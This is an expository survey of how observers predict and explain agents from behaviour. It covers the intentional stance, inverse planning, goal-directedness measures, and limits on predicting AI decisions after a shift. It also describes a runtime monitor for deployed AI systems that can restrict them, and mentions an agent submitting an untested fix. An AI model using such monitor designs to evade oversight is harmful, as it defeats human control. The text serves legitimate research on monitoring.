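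The vocabulary can reveal differences between agents that do similar work. Gao and colleagues had a language model label 100 recorded runs each of SWE-Agent and HyperAgent, two systems that try to fix software bugs. Executing made up 29.5% of the labels for SWE-Agent and 17.3% for HyperAgent, while reasoning made up 15.7% and 24.0%. The two sets of runs covered different bugs, which may account for some of the difference.

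It can also suggest patterns to look for. In one failed run, SWE-Agent noted that it should test its fix but couldn't, then submitted it anyway. Gao and colleagues then checked 32 runs and found this pattern in 4 of the 16 failures and 1 of the 16 successes. In samples this small, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur about a third of the time even if the pattern were unrelated to failure. A second pattern has better support. Reflection made up 9.5% of the labels in the last three turns of failed runs and 2.8% in successful ones, with a 95% interval for the difference of 1.2 to 12.2 percentage points.

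A vocabulary like this can bring goals into a behavioural model even when its mathematics leaves them out. Labelling a step "planning" says what the step is for. The ATLAS categories for results similarly include how useful each result was, which depends on a goal. The vocabulary also comes from papers in which researchers describe their own systems, and Gao and colleagues warn that such descriptions may reflect what an agent is meant to do and omit behaviour that only shows up in its logs. Labels such as "reasoning" and "reflecting" often apply to text that the agent wrote about its own work, which may not match the process that produced its actions.

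### Adding a hidden state

An agent may also change during observation. If a software update made the warehouse robot less careful about its battery, a table would average the old behaviour with the new. One remedy is to assume the agent has a hidden state that changes over time, and to keep estimating that state from what the agent does.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a monitor of this type for deployed AI systems. It has access only to the system's inputs and outputs. Its estimate of the hidden state has a fast part, which tracks the current interaction, and three slow parts, which represent risks from the system's data, hardware and model. At every step, the monitor predicts the next interaction, measures how surprising the actual one is, revises its estimate, and updates its parameters. If the estimated risk is too high, it can restrict the system, for instance by cutting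 off a data source.

Surprise here is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the monitor gave to what happened. Banerjee and Raju illustrate this with an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about combining medicines. Based on the assistant's past behaviour, the monitor gives a probability of 0.96 to a cautious answer and 0.04 to a confident one that cites no source and does not suggest a review. The cautious answer would have a surprise of 0.04 and the confident one 3.2. The monitor does not use surprise as a measure of risk, because a surprising answer may be correct and a harmful one may be typical.

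It is harder to tell which part of the system is responsible. A bad answer could come from poor documents or from a weak model, and Banerjee and Raju accept that behaviour alone may not distinguish them. They suggest training the monitor on cases where an experiment or an audit has already established the cause. They also prove that, under favourable conditions, the monitor can decide between two possible causes with an error probability of at most *δ* after

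*N* ≥ (8/(*I*Δ²)) ln(7/*δ*)

observations, where Δ is the size of the change and *I* measures how clearly it shows in behaviour. If *I*Δ² is 1, so that the change is about as large as the noise in one observation, 40 observations are enough for 95% confidence. A change half that size needs 159. The proof requires each cause to leave its own separate trace in behaviour and the observations to be independent, and successive interactions with an AI system often are not. CENTRY is a design with proofs and a plan for testing, and the numbers in the medical example are invented.

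### Predictions without reasons

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues noticed that their agent sometimes ran a check even though it already had the information it needed to finish the job. They could say that it delayed in ways like this 70% of the time, but not why.

The table for the warehouse robot has the same limit. It does rule out some explanations, such as that the robot charges whenever a charger is nearby, since it charged in only 1 of 50 cases when its battery was high. But the robot might be responding to its battery level, or to a timer that runs out at about the same time as the battery. Either would produce the same table, however long the observer watched. To tell them apart, someone would have to put in a fresh battery without resetting the timer and see whether the robot still went to charge.

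The table also does not show what charging is for. Suppose someone leaves a spare battery beside the robot, which has an arm that could install it. No row covers this case. An observer who thinks the robot charges in order to keep working would expect it to take the battery, but that prediction comes from attributing a goal to the robot and cannot be derived from the counts alone.

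## Explaining behaviour by beliefs and goals

An observer who expects a warehouse robot to install a spare battery assumes that it wants to keep working and knows what a battery does. Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance, and contrasted it with the physical stance and the design stance.

### Three stances

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts from what a thing is made of and the laws of physics. This works well for a rock sliding down a slope. In principle it would work for a person too, but nobody could carry out the calculation. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the physics and assumes the thing will do what its makers designed it to do. People use computers this way, clicking on icons without thinking about circuits. These predictions fail if the machine is broken, and an observer who doesn't know the design can't make them.

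The intentional stance requires neither the physics nor the design. It has four steps, which jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, takes from Dennett's best-known chapter on the subject:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will do whatever serves those wants if those beliefs are true.

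Dennett gives rules of thumb for the middle steps. An agent usually believes the truths that it has had a chance to learn from experience and that are relevant to its interests. If people are discussing AI in a pub with a football match on television, the football fans will know the score and the others may not. The observer begins with the agent's obvious wants, which for people include survival, food and comfort, and adds whatever the agent thinks will help it get them. She also begins by assuming the agent is perfectly rational, then lowers her expectations because nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs.

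The robot's battery is nearly flat, its camera faces the spare battery, its arm can install the spare, and it wants to keep working, so we predict that it will install the spare. This prediction is risky because the robot may contain nothing that connects spare batteries with staying charged.

### Predicting a chess program

Dennett's standard example is a chess-playing computer. The programmer could predict its next move by working through the code. An opponent who can't see the code can still work out the best move and expect the program to play it.

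How precisely she can predict the program's next move depends on the position. If she has just taken its queen and it can safely take hers in return, she can probably name the move. In a quiet position with thirty legal moves, five of them good, she can only narrow the choice. If she guesses each move right half the time, her chance of predicting all forty of the program's moves in a game is about one in a trillion. But if the program is strong and its opponent is a beginner, she can be almost certain it will win.

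An observer can predict the outcome of a game-playing program's match more reliably than its moves, because many different sequences of moves lead to a win, and her forecast can still be right if she guesses one move wrong. If she predicts the moves by working out which is best, her own skill also limits her accuracy, because if she could always find the best move, she would play as well as the program does.

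The method works even when the design is hidden because it relies on the rules of chess and the position on the board, which she can see. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) makes a similar point about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system. One of its neural networks plays well even without looking ahead. A mechanical description of that network would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the description "it wants to win" is four words long.

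A correct prediction can come with a wrong explanation, as with the robot driven by cultured neurons. If the program gave up a knight because it was replaying a memorised opening, an observer who says it wanted to expose the enemy king has explained the move wrongly, even if she predicted it correctly.

### What the agent can perceive

To work out what an agent ought to believe, we need some idea of what it can sense. Everyone at a chessboard sees the same position, but robots' senses vary widely and are hard to judge from their appearance. *Do You See what I See?* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2020) tested how people deal with this uncertainty in four experiments with 155 participants.

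The participants watched videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, with two containers in front of it. An experimenter put a ball in one, drew a curtain in front of the robot, and moved the ball to the other. Someone then asked the robot where the ball was. An eye-tracker recorded which of the robot's arms the participants looked at before it pointed, which showed where they expected it to point.

When the curtain was opaque, 11 of the 13 people who looked at either arm expected the robot to point to the old location. They assumed that, like a person, it couldn't see through the curtain. When the curtain was transparent, 4 of 10 expected the old location and 6 the new one, so there was no clear tendency. In a second experiment, the curtain was opaque but the containers made distinctive sounds. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that everyone assumed the robot could hear the ball move. This contradicts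 their report that all eight people looked at the arm that the article earlier associates with a robot that could not hear.

The third experiment gave the robot abilities that people didn't expect. It pointed correctly despite the opaque curtain, or incorrectly despite the transparent one. Only 26% of the first predictions were right, which is worse than guessing. Most of the improvement came after people had seen the robot respond once, when accuracy rose to 64%. Accuracy ranged from 64% to 75% over the last four trials.

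Telling people about the robot's senses in advance had a less certain effect. Those who were told made 24 correct predictions out of 38, and those who weren't made 16 out of 36, a difference that could easily be chance. Thellman and Ziemke suggest that verbal information may be of limited value, but the samples are too small to show that. In the trial with the opaque curtain, those who were told did better by 42 percentage points. On average, only 38% of participants looked at either arm early enough to be counted, so these figures are rough.

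The intentional stance therefore requires some knowledge of an agent's design. An observer can ignore how a robot plans, but she needs to know whether it can see through curtains. Similarly, an observer who thought Braitenberg's coward could see walls would find its behaviour foolish.

### Inferring goals from actions

The chess player knows what her opponent wants, but an observer often has to infer an agent's goal from its actions. This is called inverse planning, because planning starts with a goal and finds actions that achieve it. As Orseau and colleagues recount, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed in 2009 that a program could infer people's intentions this way by treating people as rational planners. Inverse reinforcement learning is the same idea in machine learning terms. Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose actions that earn a high reward, and the inverse method estimates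 the reward from the actions.

Suppose a robot in a warehouse can move one square north, south, east or west. The charger is three squares east of it, and the loading dock is three squares east and three north. The observer thinks the robot is equally likely to be heading for either one. She also assumes it takes one of its best moves 80% of the time and some other move 20% of the time.

If it wants the charger, east is the only best move, so it has a probability of 0.8, and the other three moves share the remaining 0.2. If it wants the dock, east and north are equally good and have a probability of 0.4 each. The robot then goes east, east and north:

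| Move | Probability if it wants the charger | Probability if it wants the dock |
|---|---|---|
| east | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| east | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| north | 0.067 | 0.4 |
| all three | 0.043 | 0.064 |

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal:

P(goal | moves) ∝ P(goal) × P(first move | goal) × P(second move | goal) × …

After two moves east, the robot is four times as likely to want the charger as the dock, so the charger is at 80%. The move north is six times as likely if the robot wants the dock, so the charger falls to 40% and the dock rises to 60%.

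The observer does the same arithmetic as when matching a robot to a library of known types, but gets the probabilities from a map and a goal instead of from records of earlier robots. If someone puts a shelf across the aisle, the observer can work out the new best route and predict that the robot will take it, even though no robot has taken it before.

Inferring a robot's goal from its movements works only if its mistakes are random. If a faulty sensor makes the robot turn north one aisle too early whenever it heads for the charger, each trip will make the observer more confident that it wants the dock instead. People make systematic mistakes too, so a program that infers what a person wants can make the same error.

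### Why behaviour does not settle the goal

The observer in the warehouse assumed something about how the robot turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked how much she could infer without that assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which takes the reward function and produces a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and all its biases. Their argument begins as follows:

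1. Suppose the observer already knows the agent's whole policy. Watching it for longer can't tell her anything more.
2. Her evidence rules out a planner and reward only if that planner, given that reward, would produce a different policy.
3. For any reward at all, some planner would produce the observed policy. One that ignores its reward and always outputs that policy will do.
4. Her evidence therefore rules out no reward.

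At least three odd pairs fit the robot perfectly:

| Planner | Reward | Why the robot charges |
|---|---|---|
| takes the highest-scoring action | 1 for whatever the robot in fact does, 0 for anything else | charging scores highest |
| takes the lowest-scoring action | −1 for whatever the robot in fact does, 0 for anything else | charging scores lowest |
| ignores the scores | 0 for everything | the planner always outputs this policy |

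When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference doesn't help here. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

For any pair that fits, running the planner on the reward gives the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three odd pairs in the table. So none of the three can be much longer than the shortest pair that fits. If the shortest takes 10,000 bits and the extra lines take 100, each odd pair takes at most 10,100. If the true pair takes 12,000 bits, because it has to describe the agent's biases in detail, a preference for short programs will favour the odd pairs over the true one.

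A separate difficulty is that simplicity can't distinguish an agent that wants something and pursues it well from one that wants the opposite and always gets it wrong. Any pair of a planner and a reward produces the same behaviour as a second pair, in which the reward's sign is flipped and the planner is reversed to match. The two pairs differ by only a couple of minus signs, so they are almost equally simple.

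The claim that the true pair is longer than the odd ones is a conjecture, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue for it only for human beings. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for something. A full account of a person would have to explain why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to adopt one view of which choices are rational, and people disagree about that. For a chess program, however, the true pair is a search procedure and the aim of winning, which may be about as short as any. Simplicity then wouldn't be a reason to reject the true pair, but it wouldn't single it out either, because the odd pairs would be only slightly longer and the mirror image wouldn't be longer at all.

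The observer can still predict the robot, since every pair that fits gives the same policy. A pair and its mirror image predict the same behaviour even in situations she has never seen, but they imply different things about what would be good for the robot. Someone who wants to help it would charge its battery if one pair is right and drain it if the other is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever a helper does, there is some reward under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

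"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) concludes that the observer has to add normative assumptions, about what the agent is likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which she can't get from observation alone. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person has made a mistake, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

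This seems right, and Dennett's four steps contain such assumptions, since they begin with rationality and with what the agent ought to want. But a necessary assumption can still be false of a particular agent. People have similar bodies and histories, so food and comfort are safe guesses about what a stranger wants. An observer has less basis for such guesses about an evolved robot or a trained network. Inspecting the agent's design would help a little, for instance by showing that it looks up its moves in a list instead of planning. It might not settle the sign of the agent's goal, because a programmer can write the same search as maximising a score or as minimising a penalty.

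### When goals are worth attributing

Saying that a stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws already do. According to jbkjr, Dennett holds that whether something is an agent depends on who is observing it, but that how well the intentional stance predicts its behaviour is an objective fact.

Dennett is willing to say that even a thermostat wants the room to be at a certain temperature. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a stricter condition, that a goal should unify behaviour that no single mechanism explains. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. Physiology is unlikely to reveal a feature shared by all of this behaviour and absent from the rest of what the animal does, but the goal of getting food is common to all of it. A thermostat has one mechanism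 that accounts for everything it does, so attributing a goal to it adds nothing.

Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons, and calculated how well two explanations fit each path. In the first explanation, the triangle is a device that reacts to the square in front of it and its own last move. In the second, it is an agent that is trying to reach one of the balloons and occasionally makes mistakes. The scores below are the surprise, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the whole path under each explanation, so a lower score is better.

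| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| reaching a balloon by a roundabout route | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| changing from one balloon to another on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| moving at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

If the two explanations are equally likely at the start, the straight path makes the agent about 940 times as likely as the device. The roundabout path took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it was still classified as an agent's because a simple device would hardly ever have got there. The triangle that changed balloons was classified as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed for changes of mind. Without that allowance, the agent explanation scored 92.1, which was worse than the device explanation's score.

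The result depends on which goals are listed. The wall-follower was classified as a device, but the four goals did not include "stay close to the walls".

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this comparison considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water very well, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. They propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

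The paper's example is a mouse on the middle square of three. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way the rest. It gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left. If the experimenter then puts the cheese mostly on the left and gives the mouse enough trials to notice, a mouse that wants cheese will switch to choosing left. It will also switch if the cheese is still mostly on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse usually slips the wrong way.

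The same kind of experiment can distinguish ends from means. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, a mouse that cares only about cheese will stop adjusting to the ice, because it wanted to be on the right-hand square only for the cheese there.

By this criterion, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts but the finished policy is frozen and generally doesn't. AlphaGo's network could therefore fail this test and still pass Orseau and colleagues' test, which shows whether a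 goal is a good summary of past behaviour. Kenton and colleagues' criterion shows whether the behaviour would still follow the goal if the consequences of the agent's actions changed.

The second test requires much more of the observer. She must be able to change what the agent's actions lead to, and the agent must have a chance to learn of the change. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies agents and goals correctly, but only if agents always choose optimally and the experimenter can alter every relevant cause. The procedure can also miscount agents, since it treats a person and a robot assistant with exactly the same goal as one agent.

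Failure to reach a goal is also ambiguous, because an agent may want to reach it but lack the ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore first tests an agent's basic abilities. It then changes the layout of the grid the agent moves in, without making the task harder, to see whether the agent pursues the goal just as well.

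In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They mainly criticise *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), in which Matt MacDermott and colleagues score an agent by how well a goal predicts its choices. For each level of success at the goal, MacDermott's team find the most random behaviour that would achieve it, to assume as little as possible about the agent. They then use the level whose behaviour best predicts the agent's choices. An agent scores lowest if it acts at random and highest if it always takes an action that is better than every other.

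Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections are technical. If there is no cheese in the grid, every path is equally good, and a mouse that is looking for cheese behaves like one that is wandering. They accept that researchers could easily fix such problems, but think it is harder to say what the goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or any food, or it may want to keep the cheese from another mouse. The problem gets harder when there are other agents. If one mouse sees another walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

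Experiments can answer some of these questions, for example by offering the mouse bread or removing its rival. But some finer distinctions will always remain untested, and the observer has to decide which ones matter to her. So a score for goal-directedness depends on a list of possible goals and a model of the situation, as the wall-follower showed. The score still isn't arbitrary, because two observers who agree on the list and the model will get the same result, and some of their predictions will fail if they attribute the wrong goal. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept such measures as useful tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

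Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different worry in a comment on jbkjr's essay. An agent may have behaved as if it had a certain goal in every situation so far, but this doesn't explain why it would do so in a very different one. In reply, jbkjr agreed that the observer would need further assumptions about how the agent works.

### Computing intentions from a record

*Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to attribute goals to an agent using only a record of its behaviour. The first step is to build a policy graph, a table of counts arranged as a network. Each node is a type of situation, described by a few facts such as what the agent is holding. Each link shows how often the agent took a certain action in that situation and what happened next.

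A person then suggests desires the agent might have. Each desire consists of an action and the situations in which performing it would fulfil the desire, such as docking when the battery is low and the charger is within reach. The agent's intention to fulfil a desire is the probability, calculated from the graph, that it will go on to do so. Suppose a robot with a low battery goes to the charger 80% of the time and otherwise wanders off and never comes back, and that it docks 90% of the time once it reaches the charger. Its intention to dock is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

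The user also sets a threshold, and the program attributes only intentions that reach it. With a threshold of 0.5, the program would attribute to the robot an intention to dock, but with 0.75 it would attribute none. A low threshold lets the program explain more of the agent's behaviour, but more of the explanations are wrong.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tried explaining behaviour by beliefs and goals in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make and serve onion soup. They recorded 1,500 games for each pair of artificial players and suggested desires such as putting an onion in a pot and serving soup. In one common situation, a player stood in front of a finished pot with a dish in its hands, but its intention to serve was only 0.505. The graph linked this to the player's partner, which was near the dishes and might be picking one up. A partner that had a dish but couldn't get any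 soup tended to stop cooking altogether, so the first player often let its partner serve instead. A person worked out this explanation by studying the graph, which revealed more than a table of separate actions would.

The score measures how likely an outcome is, not how much the agent wants it. A robot that moved at random in a short corridor with a charger at the end would often reach the charger. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) applies the method to recordings of self-driving cars, where it can give explanations such as "the car stopped to avoid a collision". Montese points out that a high score may mean that the car was trying to bring about the outcome or that the road made it easy. In work still in progress, she compares the score with the highest the agent could have reached if it had chosen every action to fulfil that desire. A robot that scores 0.5 when the maximum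 is 0.5 is doing all it can. If the maximum is 1, the robot either has other priorities or is making mistakes.

Like a table of counts, the graph contains no information about actions the agent has never taken, so it would give the warehouse robot's intention to fit a spare battery a value of zero.

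## Why a model that fits past behaviour can fail in new situations

A model can match everything an agent has done so far and still be wrong about what it will do next. The environment may change between the situations an observer has seen and the ones she wants to predict, which is called a shift. Someone who has watched a warehouse robot only on dry floors faces a shift when the floor gets wet. The agent may also respond to being predicted. A goalkeeper who notices that a striker always shoots left will start diving that way, and the striker may then shoot right.

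### Two models that fit the same data

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, asked how well an observer can predict an agent after a shift if everything else is in her favour. She knows the agent's goal, so she doesn't have to infer it. She also has unlimited records of what happened after each possible decision, including decisions the agent took only while exploring. They make three assumptions about the agent:

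1. It has a world model, meaning a picture of causes and effects that its choices imply it is using. Mathematically, this is a set of equations, each of which works out one variable from its causes and some hidden factors.
2. It always takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model.
3. It is grounded, which means that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer watched it.

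The world model only describes the agent's behaviour, and Bellot and colleagues make no claim about what is inside the agent. They cite proofs that some capable agents must behave as if they had a world model. For example, *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a procedure for recovering one from the policy of an agent that can pursue many different goals. The recovered model is more accurate when the agent is closer to optimal or can achieve longer sequences of goals. But it describes what the agent's own actions do in a familiar environment, which is roughly what a grounded agent already gets right. A shift may change something that the agent's actions never affected.

 

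Bellot and colleagues' main example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Each treatment either works or fails, depending partly on whether the patient's blood pressure is lower or higher. The patients fall into five equally common groups, but nobody can tell which group a patient belongs to.

| Group | Blood pressure | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | higher | works | fails |
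| 2 | lower | works | fails |
| 3 | lower | fails | works |
| 4 | higher | works | works |
| 5 | lower | fails | fails |

A works for 60% of these patients and B for 40%, so a competent AI that has to choose one treatment for everyone chooses A. Suppose the hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at the higher level. A still looks like the safe prediction, because among patients whose blood pressure was already higher, A worked every time and B only half the time.

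But the records show nothing about how groups 2, 3 and 5 would respond with higher blood pressure, because they never had it. Two world models can agree on every case in the table above and disagree about those groups:

| Group | Model 1: A | Model 1: B | Model 2: A | Model 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | works | fails | works | fails |
| 2 | fails | fails | fails | works |
| 3 | works | fails | fails | works |
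| 4 | works | works | works | works |
| 5 | works | fails | fails | works |
| Success rate | 80% | 20% | 40% | 80% |

An AI with the first model will choose A for the new patients, and an AI with the second will choose B, even though the two have behaved identically until now. The observer could run a trial to find out which treatment works better with the second drug, but she still wouldn't know which one the AI will choose, because the AI may have learned the wrong model.

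### When an observer can rule out a decision

An observer who can't predict exactly what an agent will do may still be able to rule out some of its decisions. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if at least one decision is worse than some alternative under every world model that fits the observations. They call it strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision except one. Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous decision.

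Their first theorem gives the exact conditions for a shift that fixes a variable at a known value. It is easiest to follow when the agent sees nothing about individual patients and each treatment either works or fails. With everyone's blood pressure at the higher level, A has to work for at least those patients who already had higher blood pressure and for whom it worked. B can work for everyone except those who already had higher blood pressure and for whom it failed. A is therefore certain to look better to the agent, and the observer can rule out B, if

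P(higher and A works) + P(higher and B fails) > 1

Both probabilities are shares of all patients, including those with lower blood pressure. If they add up to 1 or less, B is at least as good as A in at least one world model that fits the observations.

In the medical example, A works for the 40% of patients in groups 1 and 4, and B fails for the 20% in group 1. The sum is 0.6, so the observer can't rule out B. For A, she adds the share of patients with higher blood pressure for whom B works (20%) to the share for whom A fails (zero). That sum is 0.2, so she can't rule out A either.

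At a second, hypothetical hospital, 90 of every 100 patients already have higher blood pressure. Among those 90, A works for 81, while B works for 27 and fails for 63. As shares of all patients, A's 0.81 successes and B's 0.63 failures add up to 1.44, which is more than 1, so the observer can rule out B. Even if A failed for all ten remaining patients and B worked for all of them, A would still work for 81 patients and B for only 37.

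If the treatments don't affect blood pressure, neither probability can be greater than the share of patients who already had higher blood pressure. Their sum can therefore exceed 1 only if that share is more than half. In the first hospital it was 40%, so the observer couldn't have ruled out B even if A had cured every patient with higher blood pressure and B had cured none.

More records from the same hospital wouldn't help, because they can't show how patients respond to a blood pressure that none of them ever has. A combination lock is different because someone testing it can eventually find the code by trying every combination.

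A third treatment shows the difference between weak and strong predictability. At the second hospital, A's success rate after the shift must be between 81% and 91%, and B's between 27% and 37%. Suppose treatment C worked for 75 of the 90 patients with higher blood pressure, which gives it a range of 75% to 85%. The observer can still rule out B, but C might be better than A, so the AI is weakly but not strongly predictable. If C had worked for only 60 patients, its range would be 60% to 70%, and the observer could predict that the AI would choose A.

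### Several environments and unspecified shifts

Seeing the agent in more than one environment can narrow the range of possible world models. Bellot and colleagues' second theorem covers an agent grounded in several environments. In some of these, experimenters have already fixed some of the variables that the shift will fix.

Suppose a hospital plans to give every patient both the blood-pressure drug and a low-salt diet. If only 30% of the original patients had higher blood pressure and ate little salt, the observer can't rule out either treatment. But she may also have records of the AI from a trial in which everyone followed the diet and 80% had higher blood pressure. Suppose 70% of all the patients in the trial had higher blood pressure and were helped by A, and 50% had higher blood pressure and were not helped by B. The sum is 1.2, so she can rule out B. She can also use the theorem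 to combine environments, taking the lowest possible success rate for A from one and the highest possible rate for B from another.

The observer can predict much less if the shift is vague. Suppose the AI learns only that something about patients' blood pressure will be different, and neither it nor the observer knows what. Bellot and colleagues prove that she can't rule out any decision by the AI, whatever her records contain. In one world model that fits the records, A is certain to work and B is certain to fail, and in another the reverse is true.

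Some information about the new patients helps the observer. Bellot and colleagues imagine moving the AI from mostly young patients to older ones, 90% of whom have higher blood pressure. The AI and the observer know this percentage but not what causes the difference. For a patient with higher blood pressure, the sum in the earlier test must now exceed 2 − *q*, where *q* is the share of new patients who have it. With *q* at 0.9, the threshold is 1.1. The observer still can't rule out B in the original example, where the sum was 0.6, but she can at the second hospital, where it was 1.44. The test is cautious, so an agent that fails it may still be predictable.

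### Weaker assumptions

Real agents have some false beliefs, make some poor choices and may not want exactly what their designers intended. Bellot and colleagues relax each of their assumptions in turn. The table gives the smallest lead each treatment could have over the other in the AI's estimate, once everyone has higher blood pressure. A positive number would rule out the other treatment, and −1 means we learn nothing from the observations.

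| Assumption about the AI | A's lead over B | B's lead over A |
|---|---|---|
| all the original assumptions hold | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| its beliefs are only approximately correct | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| it pursues a closely related goal | −0.64 | −0.82 |

In the second row, the AI's probabilities can differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation, so up to a tenth of the probability can be assigned to the wrong outcomes. Bellot and colleagues estimated these figures by generating random sets of beliefs and keeping those close enough to the truth. Random sampling can miss the worst case, and direct arithmetic gives slightly lower figures of −0.6 and −0.9.

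An agent that isn't a perfect optimiser may ignore small differences between its options. If it reliably rejects a treatment only when another is better by more than *λ*, the sum in the simple test must exceed 1 + *λ*. At the second hospital, the observer could still rule out B if *λ* was below 0.44.

A mistaken goal is harder to allow for. In the third row, the AI pursues its own idea of health instead of the result that doctors measure. Bellot and colleagues assume that when the doctors' measure shows success in a patient with higher blood pressure, the AI agrees at least 90% of the time. This assumption alone can never rule out a treatment, because an AI that counted every patient as healthy would satisfy it and have no reason to prefer either treatment. The observer also needs to know how often the AI agrees about failures. If it agreed on 90% of those too, the sum at the second hospital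 would fall from 1.44 to about 1.30, which is still enough to rule out B.

Knowledge of causes can make predictions more precise. The medical AI is hard to predict because hidden differences between patients may affect both their blood pressure and how they respond to treatment. If the observer and the AI both knew there were no such differences, results from patients who already had higher blood pressure would apply to everyone. Treatment A would then work for all the new patients and treatment B for half, so the AI would choose A. Bellot and colleagues show that even a weaker assumption, that there are no such differences among patients who are alike in some other respect, narrows the range of possible predictions.

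### Perceived fairness and harm

An observer may also want to know whether an agent thinks its decisions are fair. Bellot and colleagues use a definition that compares a person's outcome with the outcome they would have had if they had belonged to a different group. Suppose a treatment works for 70% of the women who receive it. By this definition, the agent considers its decision fair if it believes the treatment would have worked equally often for the same patients had they been men.

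No record can show the same person as both a woman and a man. The AI might believe that the treatment would have worked for all of these patients if they had been men, or for none of them. The difference could therefore be anything from 30 percentage points higher to 70 points lower. The range always includes zero and spans 100 points, so behaviour alone can't show whether the AI believes it is being unfair or nearly fair. An auditor can still check whether women and men get the same treatments and results, since that doesn't depend on what the AI believes.

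Behaviour reveals more about perceived harm. Bellot and colleagues define a decision as harming a patient if she would have been better off with a baseline treatment. Suppose the baseline works for 70% of patients and the AI's choice works for 50%. The choice must harm at least 20% of patients, because the baseline would have helped that many more. It can't harm more than 50%, because it fails for only 50%. A grounded AI knows both success rates, so its estimate of the harm must also be between 20% and 50%.

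### Agents that respond to being predicted

Some agents have a reason to care whether anyone can predict them. In a competitive game, for example, a player who can predict her opponent will use the prediction, and he may change his behaviour in response. *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) shows that this can prevent perfectly rational players from ever learning to predict each other.

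Foster and Young use the game of matching pennies as an example. Ann and Ben each choose heads or tails at the same time. Ann wins if the choices match, and Ben wins if they differ. If the loser pays a dollar and both care only about money, the game has one Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. In this equilibrium, each player chooses at random, with equal chances of heads and tails. Neither can then predict the other's next choice, but both can predict its probability, which is all Foster and Young require.

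They then replace the dollar with prizes. If both players choose heads, Ben buys Ann an ice cream cone, and if both choose tails, he buys her a milkshake. If she chooses heads and he chooses tails, she buys him a Coke, and if she chooses tails and he chooses heads, she buys him a bag of chips. Ann and Ben each know how much they like the prizes and dislike paying for them, but not how much the other does.

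Suppose Ann has noticed a pattern and expects Ben to choose tails. She wants to match him, so she chooses tails. If Ben predicts this, he chooses heads, which makes her prediction wrong. Any pair of definite choices has the same problem, because one player would always rather have chosen differently. They can both predict well only if at least one chooses at random and the other knows the odds.

A rational player will choose at random only if both options are worth exactly the same to him. Suppose Ben values a Coke at 3 and chips at 1, and buying either prize for Ann at −2. If he thinks she will choose heads with probability *p*, his expected payoffs are:

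- heads: −2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 3*p*
- tails: 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 2

These are equal only when *p* is exactly 0.375. He should definitely choose heads if he puts *p* at 0.37 and tails if he puts it at 0.38.

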